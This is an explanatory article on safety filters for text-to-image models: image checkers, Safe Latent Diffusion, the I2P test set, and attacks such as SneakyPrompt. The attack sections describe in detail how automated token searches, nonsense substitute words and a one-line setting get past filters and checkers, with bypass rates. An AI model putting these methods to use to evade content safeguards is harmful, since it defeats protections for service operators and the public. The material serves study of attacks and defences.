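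To deal with small offending regions, OpenAI then made training pictures that contained them. It started from 100,000 harmless pictures and 100,000 racy ones, and in each harmless picture it pasted a racy one over a random region covering 20% of the area. A model trained only on these might have learned to detect the edges of the pasted region regardless of its content, so OpenAI also made a copy of each picture with another harmless picture pasted in the same place, and labelled that copy harmless.

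The last change was to how the checker crops a finished picture. It had used only a central crop, so it could miss anything near the ends of a wide or tall picture. OpenAI switched to three crops, either left, centre and right or top, centre and bottom, and kept the highest score. In the simplified model of dilution, a cat that is one of nine equal things scores 0.33, which is below a threshold of 0.4, so the checker allows the picture. A crop containing the cat and only three of the other things scores 0.5, so the checker refuses it.

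OpenAI tested each version on 64 difficult racy images, many with only a small offending area. It reported the results as percentages, from which readers can calculate the number of images.

| Change, added to those above it | Images caught, of 64 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 1 | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 7 | 10.9% |
| Relabelling with Microsoft's classifier | 24 | 37.5% |
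| More relabelled data | 31 | 48.4% |
| Pictures with pasted regions | 41 | 64.1% |
| Three crops | 50 | 78.1% |

The pasted regions and the three crops together account for 19 of the 49 additional images. Cleaner labels account for 24, so they helped at least as much as the two measures aimed at small regions. The crops also depended on the earlier improvements. When OpenAI added them to the first version, the number of images caught rose only from one to two, because that version still couldn't recognise most of the content in the crops.

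Taking the highest of three scores gives a harmless picture three chances of being refused, but the false positive rate on a separate test set stayed at 10.4%, down from 22.3% before the series of changes. The detection rate on that set barely moved over the same series. The 64 images probably make the first version look worse than it was, since it caught 73.5% of the racy images in a test set called "alpha". The final version caught 93.9% of them, but 14 of the 64 images still got past it, and the test covered only racy content.

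Checking images in ever smaller pieces wouldn't close the remaining gap. *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025), a study of how harmful material might slip into training data, divided 20 dangerous images into patches and ran each patch through OpenAI's public moderation tool. With an 8-way split, the tool flagged only 9% of the patches, because many were recognisable as harmful only in combination.

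### What newer checkers still miss

Image checkers now cover more than nudity. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested three of them on 1,500 AI-generated pictures that people had rated for five kinds of harm. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 68.6% of the violent pictures, which the original Stable Diffusion checker did not look for. Of the pictures the tool flagged as violent, 93.4% were.

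For sexual content, 98.2% of the tool's flags were right, but it caught only 30.4% of the offending pictures. Many of the misses came from the cut-off, because the study counted a picture as flagged only if it scored above 0.5 but counted even mildly sexual pictures as offending. The scores were still informative, since a randomly chosen sexual picture scored higher than a randomly chosen other picture 92% of the time. A lower cut-off would therefore catch more sexual pictures but also raise more false alarms.

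The tool caught 4.3% of hateful pictures, and a lower cut-off wouldn't help, because its scores separated hateful pictures from others no better than chance. It had no separate category for hateful images, so the researchers used its highest score in any category. Amazon's Rekognition was never wrong when it flagged a picture as hateful, but it found only 6.8% of them. People also find hateful pictures harder to judge; the eight raters agreed less about hate speech and stereotypes than about sex or violence.

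Some unsafe images pass the checker because of their form, even when it can detect their subject in other images. *UnsafeBench* took unsafe images that three classifiers had identified correctly and either made them look like oil paintings or rearranged them as grids of smaller pictures. Detection generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid finer. The developers had trained the classifiers on real-world images, but a generator can produce paintings and grids on request.

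Optical illusions cause an even larger drop in accuracy. For example, the hills and shadows of a landscape can form the outline of a cat that people notice when they step back. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested six moderation classifiers, four of them commercial, on 1,571 AI-generated pictures with hateful messages hidden this way. Their accuracy fell to 0.209 for hidden hate speech and 0.245 for hidden symbols. Checking the finished picture therefore stops word substitution only if the classifier can detect what a person would see.

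The newest kind of checker reads a written policy along with the picture, so a company can change its rules without training a new model. For example, a service that bans cat pictures could decide to allow them in veterinary advice. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checkers follow the policy or just react to risky content. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases, and nearly every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others.

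Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model from Meta, was correct in 51.4% of cases, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.4 scored 67.8%, and Song and colleagues' model, which they trained on pairs of policies that require opposite decisions about the same image, scored 78.1%. People scored 89%. The test involved changes of policy rather than attacks, but a checker that misapplies its rules will refuse innocent users and let forbidden pictures through.

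### A checker that users can switch off

People who run an open model on their own computers can leave out any of these checkers. Stable Diffusion users could do this without editing the checker's code. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for an online course, explained that a new release of Diffusers, a popular library for running these models, could turn the checker off with a single setting. It included a request to do this only for research and never in anything open to the public. Others changed how strict the checker was. Hugging Face's *test-model / safety_checker.py* (2023), a user's altered copy of the code, starts with an adjustment of −0.008 instead of the original 0, so a picture must exceed each threshold by an extra 0.008 before the checker blocks it.

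Some users wanted to turn the safety checker on. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik found that the standard setup for Stable Diffusion 2.1 didn't include it, and another user explained how to add it by hand.

Companies that run open models for other people can decide for them, at least in part, whether the safety checker stays on. According to Replicate's *safety checking*, the company keeps the checker on for anyone who runs Stable Diffusion XL or Flux, another open model, through its website. Because the checker sometimes flags harmless pictures, customers who connect their own software can turn it off and use another safety check instead.

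## Steering generation away from unsafe content, and the I2P test set

An image checker can only discard an unsafe picture, but a developer who controls the denoising process can try to prevent the unsafe content and still give the user a picture. One well-known method for doing this is Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion. They published it with a test set called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which researchers were still using in 2026 to measure how often a generator produces unsafe pictures.

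I2P consists of prompts that ordinary people typed into Stable Diffusion, not attacks chosen for their ability to get past a safeguard.

### Collecting and scoring the prompts

The team first tried a set of toxic text fragments meant for language models, but Stable Diffusion produced pictures of random letters for many of them. In September and October 2022 they used Lexica, a search site that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with the prompts behind them. They searched for 26 words and phrases, such as "theft" and "bullying", and collected the prompts from up to 250 top results for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

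Lexica's search compares the CLIP embedding of the query with those of the pictures and ignores the text of the prompts. A search for "cat" therefore returns pictures that look like cats, whatever prompts produced them. This helps explain why so few I2P prompts contain offensive language. Perspective, an automatic tool that scores text for toxicity, rated only 1.5% of them (about 70) as toxic. A prompt can score low and still ask for a disturbing picture, for example by describing a wound in polite language. A prompt's score was only weakly related to how often it produced inappropriate pictures, so a filter for bad words would miss most of the prompts that produce them.

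To measure the problem, Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran two classifiers on them. One, Q16, was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated on a scale from immoral to moral. The team says those photographs included almost no explicit nudity, so they added NudeNet, a nudity detector, and counted only its detections of exposed genitals. They classed a picture as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

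By this standard, 39% of the pictures were inappropriate. The rate was highest for shocking images, at 52%, and lowest for harassment and illegal activity, at 34%. A user could expect the worst of 25 prompts from the set to give inappropriate pictures 96% of the time.

The 39% is probably too high, because Q16 is strict. The team put the classifiers' false positive rate at roughly 9%. If they wrongly flag 9% of harmless pictures and miss no bad ones, the true share is

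$$\frac{0.39-0.09}{1-0.09}\approx0.33$$

which is still a third of the pictures.

### Unsafe pictures that nobody asked for

Stable Diffusion learned from a collection of 2.32 billion web pictures with English captions. The collection's creators had labelled images that might be inappropriate but did not remove them, and neither did Stable Diffusion's developers. A generator trained this way learns both what a phrase means and what else tends to appear in pictures captioned with it. If web photos of balls of wool often include a cat, a service meant to be cat-free may draw one for a user who asked only for wool.

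Schramowski and colleagues tested this with a short, neutral phrase about people's physique, changing only the nationality. They generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% showed explicit nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. The training data had the same skew. Of the 100 training images closest to the Japanese version of the phrase, 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

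Stable Diffusion 2.0 partly tests this explanation, because its developers had removed sexual images from the training data. Nudity in the nationality test fell from about a third of pictures to 12%. But the overall I2P rate stayed about the same, at 40%, because the rates for hate and harassment rose slightly. Version 2.0 also used a different text encoder, so the filtering may not account for the whole change.

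Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, found this problem in a range of text-to-image generators. *ART* (2024) describes a larger search of Lexica that used 81 keywords. The search kept a prompt only if all three text classifiers rated it safe and at least one of three image classifiers flagged its picture. It still yielded 15,607 prompts, although some of the flags must be false alarms, since one image classifier was enough.

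### The safety term

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction to the two in classifier-free guidance. It makes this one with a written description of unsafe content, and steers away from it:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)-\gamma\big]$$

Without $\gamma$, this is ordinary guidance, with $s$ in place of the earlier $1+w$. The safety term is

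$$\gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z,u)-\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

where $u$ is the embedded description of unsafe content. The square bracket holds what that description would add to the prediction, and $\mu$ controls how much of it to subtract. The default description lists 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity" and "theft", but a developer can replace it with any text, such as "cat".

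Subtracting the unsafe direction everywhere would also distort harmless pictures. The method therefore calculates $\mu$ separately for every number in the latent:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min(1,\;s_S\,|d|) & \text{if } d<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad d=\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z,u)$$

(The original paper prints "max" instead of "min" in this formula, but its text describes a cap, and the code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion* limits the value to 1.) The method leaves that number alone if the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the unsafe one by at least the threshold $\lambda$, and corrects it otherwise. The scale $s_S$ is typically 1,000, so any difference larger than 0.001 reaches the cap, and $\mu$ works almost like an on-off switch.

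Two further settings control the timing. During a warm-up of, say, the first 10 of 50 steps, the system calculates the safety term but doesn't apply it, which lets the layout of the picture form as usual. Momentum then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. At each step the system adds $s_m\nu_t$ to the safety term, where $\nu_t$ is a running average of earlier safety terms:

$$\nu_{t+1}=\beta_m\nu_t+(1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$$

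If a number in the latent needs the same correction $g$ at every step, the total correction $\gamma$ settles at $g/(1-s_m)$, the solution of $\gamma=g+s_m\gamma$. With $s_m=0.5$, momentum eventually doubles the correction. The average also builds up during the warm-up, so the first correction the system applies is already strong.

### One denoising step on the cat-free service

Suppose a user asks for "a ball of wool on a windowsill" and the generator has begun to add a cat. The service uses "cat" as its unsafe description, with $s=7.5$, $s_S=1{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.01$. The example takes place after the warm-up and ignores momentum. The table tracks two numbers in the latent, one where the cat is forming and one at the edge of the windowsill. The predictions are invented.

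| | Where the cat is forming | Edge of the windowsill |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with an empty prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prediction with the user's prompt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Prediction with "cat" | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Difference $d$ (user's prompt minus "cat") | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| $\mu$ | 1 | 0 |
| Safety term $\gamma$ | 0.30 | 0 |
| Noise estimate with ordinary guidance | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Noise estimate with the safety term | −0.65 | 1.60 |

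In the first column, $d$ is below the threshold, so the system subtracts the full pull of "cat". The estimate changes from $0.10+7.5\times0.20=1.60$ to $0.10+7.5\times(0.20-0.30)=-0.65$, and this part of the picture moves away from a cat while the windowsill stays the same.

The threshold is a crude test for resemblance to a cat, because it depends on which prediction is larger. If the user's prompt had given −0.10 in the second column, $d$ would have been −0.22, and the system would have corrected that number slightly even though the prompt was already moving it in the opposite direction from "cat".

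### Four strengths and their results

The developers proposed four settings and tested each on I2P. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a large set of generated pictures differs from real photographs, so lower is better.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | $s_S$ | $\lambda$ | $s_m$ | Inappropriate pictures on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
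| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

The team believed that most of the remaining 9% were false alarms. A simpler method, the negative prompt, replaces the empty prompt in ordinary guidance with the unsafe description. It reached 18%, about the same as Medium, but it changed every picture substantially and offered no finer control.

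I2P favoured the method because 14 of the 20 terms in the default description had also been search terms for collecting I2P, so the defence targeted almost exactly the content that the test contained. In the nationality test, which used a phrase from outside I2P, the Strong setting cut nudity from 35% to about 9% on average, and from over 75% to 12% for Japan. Countries with high rates before still tended to have higher rates afterwards.

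Picture quality, as measured by FID, worsened with each setting. FID doesn't always match what people prefer, so Schramowski and colleagues also showed crowd workers pairs of pictures made with and without the safety term. At every setting, workers rated the version with the safety term as good as or better than the original in 62% to 64% of comparisons. The team reports that workers preferred the safety version outright more often at stronger settings, possibly because these made pictures more cheerful, with happy pets for instance.

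The method needs no retraining, but it makes three predictions at each step instead of two, which increases the network's computation by about 50%. It also works only if the generator has learned to represent unsafe content, so the team advised against removing all unsafe images from the training data. They also warned that reversing the sign of the safety term would make the generator produce mainly inappropriate images.

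### Ordinary prompts and adversarial prompts

A score of 9% on I2P means that people who type this sort of prompt will rarely get an unsafe picture. It is much less informative about how often someone who wants one will succeed. The prompts in I2P came from people using Stable Diffusion without the safety term, so none of them had reworded a prompt because the term spoiled a picture. An attacker would reword prompts for that reason, and would care about the best wording found, not the average.

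The formula allows this. In the cat example, suppose some wording pushes the first prediction to 0.60, beyond the 0.40 that "cat" gives. Then $d$ is 0.20, which is above the threshold, and the safety term for that number drops to zero. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, optimised the wording of 95 I2P prompts. At the Max setting, this raised the number that produced nudity from 2 to 40.

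Researchers who study attacks therefore use I2P as a source of starting prompts. *AutoPrompt* (2025) discards every I2P prompt that already produces an unsafe picture on the defended generator, so that any later success must come from the attack. *SteerDiff* (Zhang, He and Chen, 2024) reports the rate of unsafe pictures from the original prompts separately from the attack success rate. The I2P team later released a separate subset, *I2P - Adversarial Samples*, with prompts that were also likely to pass a commercial service's prompt filter.

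### I2P in 2025 and 2026, and newer test sets

Recent papers apply I2P to generators that didn't exist when its prompts were written. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses it on models that build pictures piece by piece, still with Q16 and NudeNet to classify the images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses 220 of the prompts as one of several sets. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a defence trained on 3,390 I2P prompts and also tested on prompts from I2P, so a good score is less informative about other kinds of prompt.

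I2P prompts now produce few unsafe pictures even without a defence. *InGuard* (2026) reports that I2P's sexual prompts produced pornographic pictures between 3% and 16% of the time on five recent open generators. At 3%, a defence has almost nothing left to improve. The paper's new test set, RevGen, reached 31% to 77%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 35% that Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored on I2P's sexual category, because the judge was different.

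Newer generators can still be unsafe despite the low rates. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,432 prompts that state the risky content clearly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced that content for 79% of them, compared with 92% for Stable Diffusion 3. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had dropped prompts that didn't work on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. But Janus-Pro and HiDream, two newer models not used in the selection, also scored 89% and 90%. The likely reason is that better generators follow instructions more closely. I2P's prompts are often muddled, and the researchers argue that such prompts produce risky pictures largely by chance.

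Newer test sets try to fix this by checking that their prompts produce unsafe pictures. *Six-CD* (2024) includes subsets of prompts that did so in at least four of five attempts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also extends the categories to copyright and politics, and includes human-written explanations of what makes each picture risky, so that a judge knows what to look for.

However, clear prompts are easy to catch with keywords. A keyword list written for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's rate from 79% to 12%, because the prompts mostly name the unsafe content directly. I2P is still useful for testing prompts whose wording gives little sign that the image will be unsafe.

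RevGen adds a measure of the harm that safeguards do to innocent users. It uses a model's descriptions of real images as prompts, graded by severity, and also includes harmless prompts close to the forbidden ones. One describes a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles the cartoon character Doraemon but isn't him. For the cat-free service, an equivalent prompt would describe a fox curled up on a windowsill, and a safeguard that refused or spoiled that picture would lose points.

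## Searching for substitute tokens by trial and error

A person had to think up the diluted prompts and visual synonyms described so far. In 2023, Yang and colleagues introduced SneakyPrompt, a program that searches for the wording itself, which they call the first automated attack of its kind. It takes a prompt that a service refuses and replaces the offending word with other tokens until the service returns a picture close to what the original prompt asked for. The team posted a first version of the paper that May and published the final one at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

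SneakyPrompt needs very little information about the filter. It only has to detect a refusal, such as an error message or a black image. Rando and colleagues could read the code of Stable Diffusion's checker, but outsiders didn't know whether DALL·E 2 checked the prompt, the picture or both.

### A boundary through the cat prompts

Yang and colleagues explain the attack geometrically, treating each prompt as a point in embedding space. A filter's boundary separates refused prompts from accepted ones. The prompts that produce a certain kind of image, such as images of cats, form a region. If the boundary cuts through that region, some accepted prompts still produce cats, and the attacker has to find one of them.

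The developers could move the boundary outwards until the whole region is on the refused side. But the service would then start refusing nearby prompts too, such as those for foxes, toy tigers and balls of wool.

The team's measurements fit the assumption that the boundary cuts through the region. The team rescaled each filter's output so that anything above 0.5 meant a refusal. The original prompts, or the pictures made from them, averaged between 0.546 and 1.000, depending on the filter. After the search, the averages were between 0 and 0.482. The pictures stayed close to the original meaning. Their average similarity to the original prompts was 0.267 to 0.289, compared with 0.298 for pictures made from the original prompts with the filter switched off.

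The similarity result is partly circular, because the program normally stopped only when a picture scored at least 0.26. The filter scores are more informative. Every filter except the word list, which returns only yes or no, gave the successful prompts an average score between 0.41 and 0.48. These averages are not far below the cut-off, as we'd expect from a search that stops soon after crossing a boundary. A slightly stricter cut-off would therefore have blocked many of these prompts, but the program would then have kept searching.

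Results are less consistent when the filter checks images, because the same prompt produces a different image each time. A prompt near the filter's decision boundary may pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

### How the search works

SneakyPrompt first finds the words most likely to have caused the refusal, using a list of sensitive words or, if none matches, a text classifier. It leaves the rest of the prompt alone and puts several tokens from CLIP's vocabulary in place of each sensitive word. With the team's usual settings, it used three tokens per word and had 29,127 candidates for each, so the number of possible replacements for one word was

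$$29{,}127^3\approx 2.5\times10^{13}$$

or about 25 trillion. Nobody can submit that many prompts, so the program has to learn from the ones it does submit.

It does this with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Here a small neural network assigns a probability to each combination of tokens. The program draws a combination $C$, sends the new prompt to the service, and calculates the reward for query number $q$:

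$$r_q=\begin{cases}\text{similarity of the picture to the original prompt} & \text{if the service returns a picture}\\[2pt] -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if it refuses}\end{cases}$$

$Q$ is the most queries the attacker will spend on one prompt, which was 60 in the main experiments. The program measures similarity as the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. The program then adjusts the network by one small step that reduces

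$$-r_q\,\ln P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the probability that the network gave to the combination. A positive reward makes that combination more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose an attacker wants the cat-free service to draw "a cat asleep on a windowsill". The service refuses the twelfth attempt, so the reward is −12/600, or −0.02. The thirteenth produces a picture of a fox with a similarity of 0.22. That is a much larger reward in absolute terms, so the network shifts strongly towards tokens like those. The program continues because 0.22 is below the 0.26 it needs. The fourteenth attempt produces a cat, scores 0.27, and ends the search. (These scores are invented.)

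The penalty for a refusal grows from about −0.002 on the first query to −0.1 on the sixtieth. After five refusals in a row, the program also starts replacing another word in the prompt, in case it had picked the wrong one.

The reward combines the two conditions for an adversarial prompt. A refused prompt gets no reward, and an accepted prompt for a bicycle gets a smaller reward than one for a cat.

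### Why "mowwly" produced a cat

In the 2023 version of Yang and colleagues' cat and dog demonstration, the search replaced "cat" with "mowwly" in a sentence about a sunny window. The prompt passed the filter, and DALL·E 2 generated an image of a cat.

CLIP's tokenizer splits unfamiliar strings such as "mowwly" into fragments. The fragments still produce an embedding, and the generator draws whatever it has learned to draw for that part of the embedding space. They may carry associations from real words, as Millière suggested for the made-up names of birds and butterflies.

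The rest of the sentence helps too. An encoder like CLIP's reads the tokens together, and an unknown thing in a sunny window is more likely to be a cat than a vehicle. The final version of the paper has an even clearer example, in which the search replaced "cat" with "glucose" in a sentence about petting something adorable and little. DALL·E 2 again drew a cat. "Glucose" has no obvious connection to cats, so the phrase about petting was probably the main reason it drew one.

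The examples also reflect selection, because the program tries many invented words and keeps one that produces a cat. Most wouldn't, but with trillions of combinations available, some will be close to "cat" by chance. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much each of these explanations contributes.

In the final version's demonstration, the added filter was a modified copy of Stable Diffusion's image checker. It compared the finished picture, rather than prompt words such as "glucose", with "cat" and "dog", so the search had to find pictures that people would recognise as cats but that scored below the threshold. The same method therefore works on a filter that checks only the image, even though the attacker changes only the prompt.

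### Seven filters

For the main test, the team used 200 prompts for prohibited images, which they had ChatGPT write, and 100 harmless prompts about cats or dogs. They put six filters around Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and attacked DALL·E 2 as OpenAI ran it. The last column of the table covers prompts that had worked once and that the team resubmitted.

| Filter | Original prompts blocked | Bypass rate after a search | Average queries | Bypass rate when used again |
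|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sensitive words | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own image checker | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| Image classifier based on CLIP | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
| Image classifier for cats and dogs | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
| DALL·E 2's own filters | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

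The word list blocked every original prompt but was the easiest to get past, taking just over two queries on average. Stable Diffusion's checker let through 37% of the original prompts, so an attacker often didn't need to search.

Reinforcement learning reduces the number of queries the attack needs, but the attack can work without it. Against Stable Diffusion's checker, picking tokens at random also succeeded every time, though it took an average of 1,094 queries, compared with 9.51 with reinforcement learning. Roughly one random replacement in a thousand therefore worked, which suggests that the accepted part of the region isn't small.

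Two methods that chose tokens by their closeness to the original prompt needed fewer queries (189 and 405) than random choice, but succeeded less often (78% and 87%). Both compared only the texts and did not use the service's earlier responses to choose the next token.

Older tools for fooling text classifiers did surprisingly well against this checker. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, got past it 99.2% of the time with an average of 27.56 queries, and TextBugger managed 100% with 41.45. But their pictures differed more from the intended ones. Their FID scores, which here measure the distance between two sets of generated pictures, were 149 for TextFooler and 166 for TextBugger, compared with 108 for SneakyPrompt. A method by Maus and colleagues searches for meaningless tokens that produce a chosen subject, but it doesn't account for filters and got nothing past the checker in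 5,000 queries.

Keeping the text encoder secret gave almost no protection in this test. The search always succeeded, taking 9.60 queries on average when the attacker's encoder matched the generator's and 9.51 when it didn't. The only advantage of a matching encoder was that the pictures were somewhat closer to the intended ones.

### Do larger filters resist better?

Yang and colleagues conclude that filters with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) are more robust. The text classifier had about 67 million, far more than any other filter they could inspect, and it was the only one of the six filters on Stable Diffusion that stopped a sizeable share of the attacks. A larger classifier can learn a more complicated boundary between allowed and forbidden content, so it could plausibly separate the two more accurately.

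This conclusion depends mostly on that one classifier. Among the image filters, the one based on CLIP had about 216,000 parameters and took 22.28 queries to defeat, while a classifier with 2.3 million took 17.18. The team attributes this exception to CLIP, which learned from text as well as images. The parameter counts are also questionable. The team counts Stable Diffusion's checker as having zero parameters because it compares embeddings with fixed thresholds, but CLIP's large image encoder produces those embeddings.

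The text classifier also differed from the image filters in its input. It was trained on Reddit posts and judged the prompt's wording, whereas an image filter has no access to the strange tokens in the prompt. To test whether size matters, the team would have had to compare small and large versions of the same filter, trained on the same data.

### What the 57% on DALL·E 2 means

DALL·E 2 was the hardest target. The search got 57.15% of prompts through, with an average of 24.49 queries. The number of queries varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 20.85. Among the older attacks, TextBugger got 1% of its prompts through, while TextFooler, three other methods, and the diluted prompts of Rando and colleagues got none through.

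The 57.15% is a bypass rate, so it doesn't say how many pictures a person would have judged to break the rules. The best available evidence on that is the FID between the pictures and a large collection of real prohibited images. It was 187 for DALL·E 2. For comparison, unfiltered Stable Diffusion scored 113 with the original prompts, and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. The DALL·E 2 pictures were therefore closer to the prohibited images than pet pictures were, but less close than those from an unfiltered generator. (When people checked the images in a later test on DALL·E 3, the attack failed.)

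The paper's reviewers were concerned that DALL·E 2 was the only commercial filter in the study. The team replied that many other services had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much. Before publication, the team reported the results to OpenAI and Stability AI. OpenAI didn't respond, but it later updated its models, according to ZME Science. Stability AI said it would like to work with the team on stronger filters.

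### Using a prompt again

A prompt that has already worked is more likely to work again against some filters than others, as the table shows. A filter that checks only the prompt returns the same result every time, so a prompt that has passed once will keep passing until the developers change the filter. An image checker evaluates a new picture each time, and on Stable Diffusion 28% to 41% of repeated attempts failed.

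On DALL·E 2, every repeated prompt passed. This looks more like a text filter at work, although the service may also have had an image check that these pictures passed. Villa and colleagues later found several checks in a row in the DALL·E systems. But the pictures from repeated prompts looked less like real prohibited images. Their FID to those images rose from 187 to 243, more than halfway to the score for cats and dogs. Reusing a prompt gives whatever picture the generator produces next, rather than the best one found during a search.

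Published prompts can also stop working. PetaPixel tried the study's nonsense words on DALL·E and got no prohibited images (*Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts*, 2023). This quick test doesn't show whether OpenAI had changed its filters or the words just failed that time.

### The cost of asking

Because queries cost money, SneakyPrompt's developers treated a low number of them as a goal in its own right. For DALL·E 2, if the average of 24.49 includes the failed searches, an attacker would have needed

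$$\frac{24.49}{0.5715}\approx 43$$

queries for each prompt that got through. That's affordable for one picture but adds up for someone who wants thousands.

The queries can also give the attacker away, since few ordinary users keep resubmitting a sentence with strings like "mowwly" in it. A company that notices can slow the account down or close it. The paper's experiments didn't include any such response, so its figures apply only to attackers whose accounts are left alone.

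Monitoring would work less well against short searches, since one that gets past a word list in two queries barely stands out. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that runs most of the search on the attacker's own computer. It compares the embedding of each new prompt with that of the original and contacts the service only when the two are close enough. Against Stable Diffusion's checker, this version cut the average number of queries from 9.51 to 2.18 and still succeeded 96.42% of the time. However, the pictures were further from the intended ones (an FID of 149 instead of 108), and only 55% of the prompts worked when used again.

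### Defences that the team proposed

The 2023 version of the paper lists four possible defences.

One defense is to check the prompt token by token instead of as a whole sentence. Yang and colleagues expected this to block SneakyPrompt, because checking a replacement token alone would reveal its sensitive meaning. This seems plausible for "mowwly" if its embedding is close to that of "cat". It seems less promising for "glucose", which has no suspicious meaning on its own.

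A simpler defence is to refuse any word that isn't in a dictionary. The team called this naive but noted that no existing filter did it. They also predicted that an attacker could get round it by searching only among real words, and confirmed this in the final version of the paper. They added a filter against non-English words to each of the other filters on Stable Diffusion and limited the search to the 10,000 most common English words, which still allow a trillion three-word combinations. The searches took at most about four more queries on average, and the success rate fell noticeably only against the text classifier, from 79% to 74%. With the dictionary filter added, the success rate of TextBugger, which relies on misspellings, dropped from 100% to 36% against Stable Diffusion's checker.

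A third option is adversarial training, in which developers add successful adversarial prompts to the filter's training data. This moves the filter's decision boundary to cover those prompts, but the team warned that attackers may then find others, as they have with image classifiers trained the same way.

The last proposal is to remove the sensitive concept from the generator, for example by filtering its training data. Neither "cat" nor "mowwly" would then produce a cat. But the team acknowledged that people might still get a cat picture with visual synonyms. The final version adds that SneakyPrompt could attack such a generator too, since the attack needs only the generator's output, but it reports no test of this.

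The list doesn't include a limit on refused prompts per account. Such a limit wouldn't repair the filter, but it would restrict the repeated attempts that the search depends on. It would have been most useful for DALL·E 2, where the average search needed about 24 queries.

### Later searches

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, reran SneakyPrompt on SDXL-Turbo, a newer and faster relative of Stable Diffusion. Three of SneakyPrompt's original developers were on the team. On three sets of prompts, the attack always got past a word list, with an average of two to five queries. Against the CLIP-based image classifier from the original study, it succeeded 97% to 100% of the time and needed between 4.5 and 10 queries, down from 22. The prompts were also different, so the newer generator may not explain the drop in queries.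 A trained text filter again did better than the other filters.

Jiang and colleagues criticise the method for using many queries and producing prompts that don't make sense as sentences. They found that when a language model first rewrote the prompt and the search began from that version, the average number of queries needed against the image classifier fell to between one and three. But the pictures were further from the originals on all three sets, and on one the FID rose from 128 to 222.

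*HTS-Attack* (2024) chooses tokens differently, using a heuristic search guided by rules of thumb. It is also meant for attackers who can't obtain a model's gradients.

MacPrompt, which Ye and colleagues published in January 2026, automates Millière's technique of mixing languages and refines the invented words based on the images they produce. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 200 prompts for prohibited images. All of its prompts got past a word list. Latent Guard, a filter that works on embeddings, let through about 80%, and a trained text classifier let through 70% of the sexual prompts and 98% of the violent ones.

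Some rival attacks passed individual filters more often than MacPrompt but didn't always produce more of the intended images. DACA got 98% of its sexual prompts past Latent Guard, compared with 82% for MacPrompt. When the generator had no filter, however, only 18% of DACA's sexual prompts produced a sexual image at the first attempt, compared with 56% for MacPrompt. For violence, both attacks got 80% of their prompts past the filter, and DACA produced violent images more often on the unfiltered generator.

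In a harmless test, MacPrompt replaced the words for dogs, cats, birds and cars, and an image classifier checked each image for the right subject. On the ordinary generator, 86% of the cat prompts produced a cat on the first attempt, and 98% did within five. The replacement words clearly kept the original meaning for the generator.

Ye and colleagues then used the prompts on generators from which developers had erased the object, without tuning them again. Against one erasure method, called ESD, 32% of the cat prompts worked at the first attempt and 74% within five. If all the prompts were equally good and each attempt was independent, five attempts would have given

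$$1-(1-0.32)^5\approx 0.85$$

so some prompts must have been much better than others. MMP-Attack, an earlier method designed for objects, reached 20% and 56% against ESD. It did better than MacPrompt against another erasure method, with 60% and 86% compared with 44% and 80%.

The attack also worked on two commercial services, including DALL·E 3, where Ye and colleagues report a success rate of 65%.

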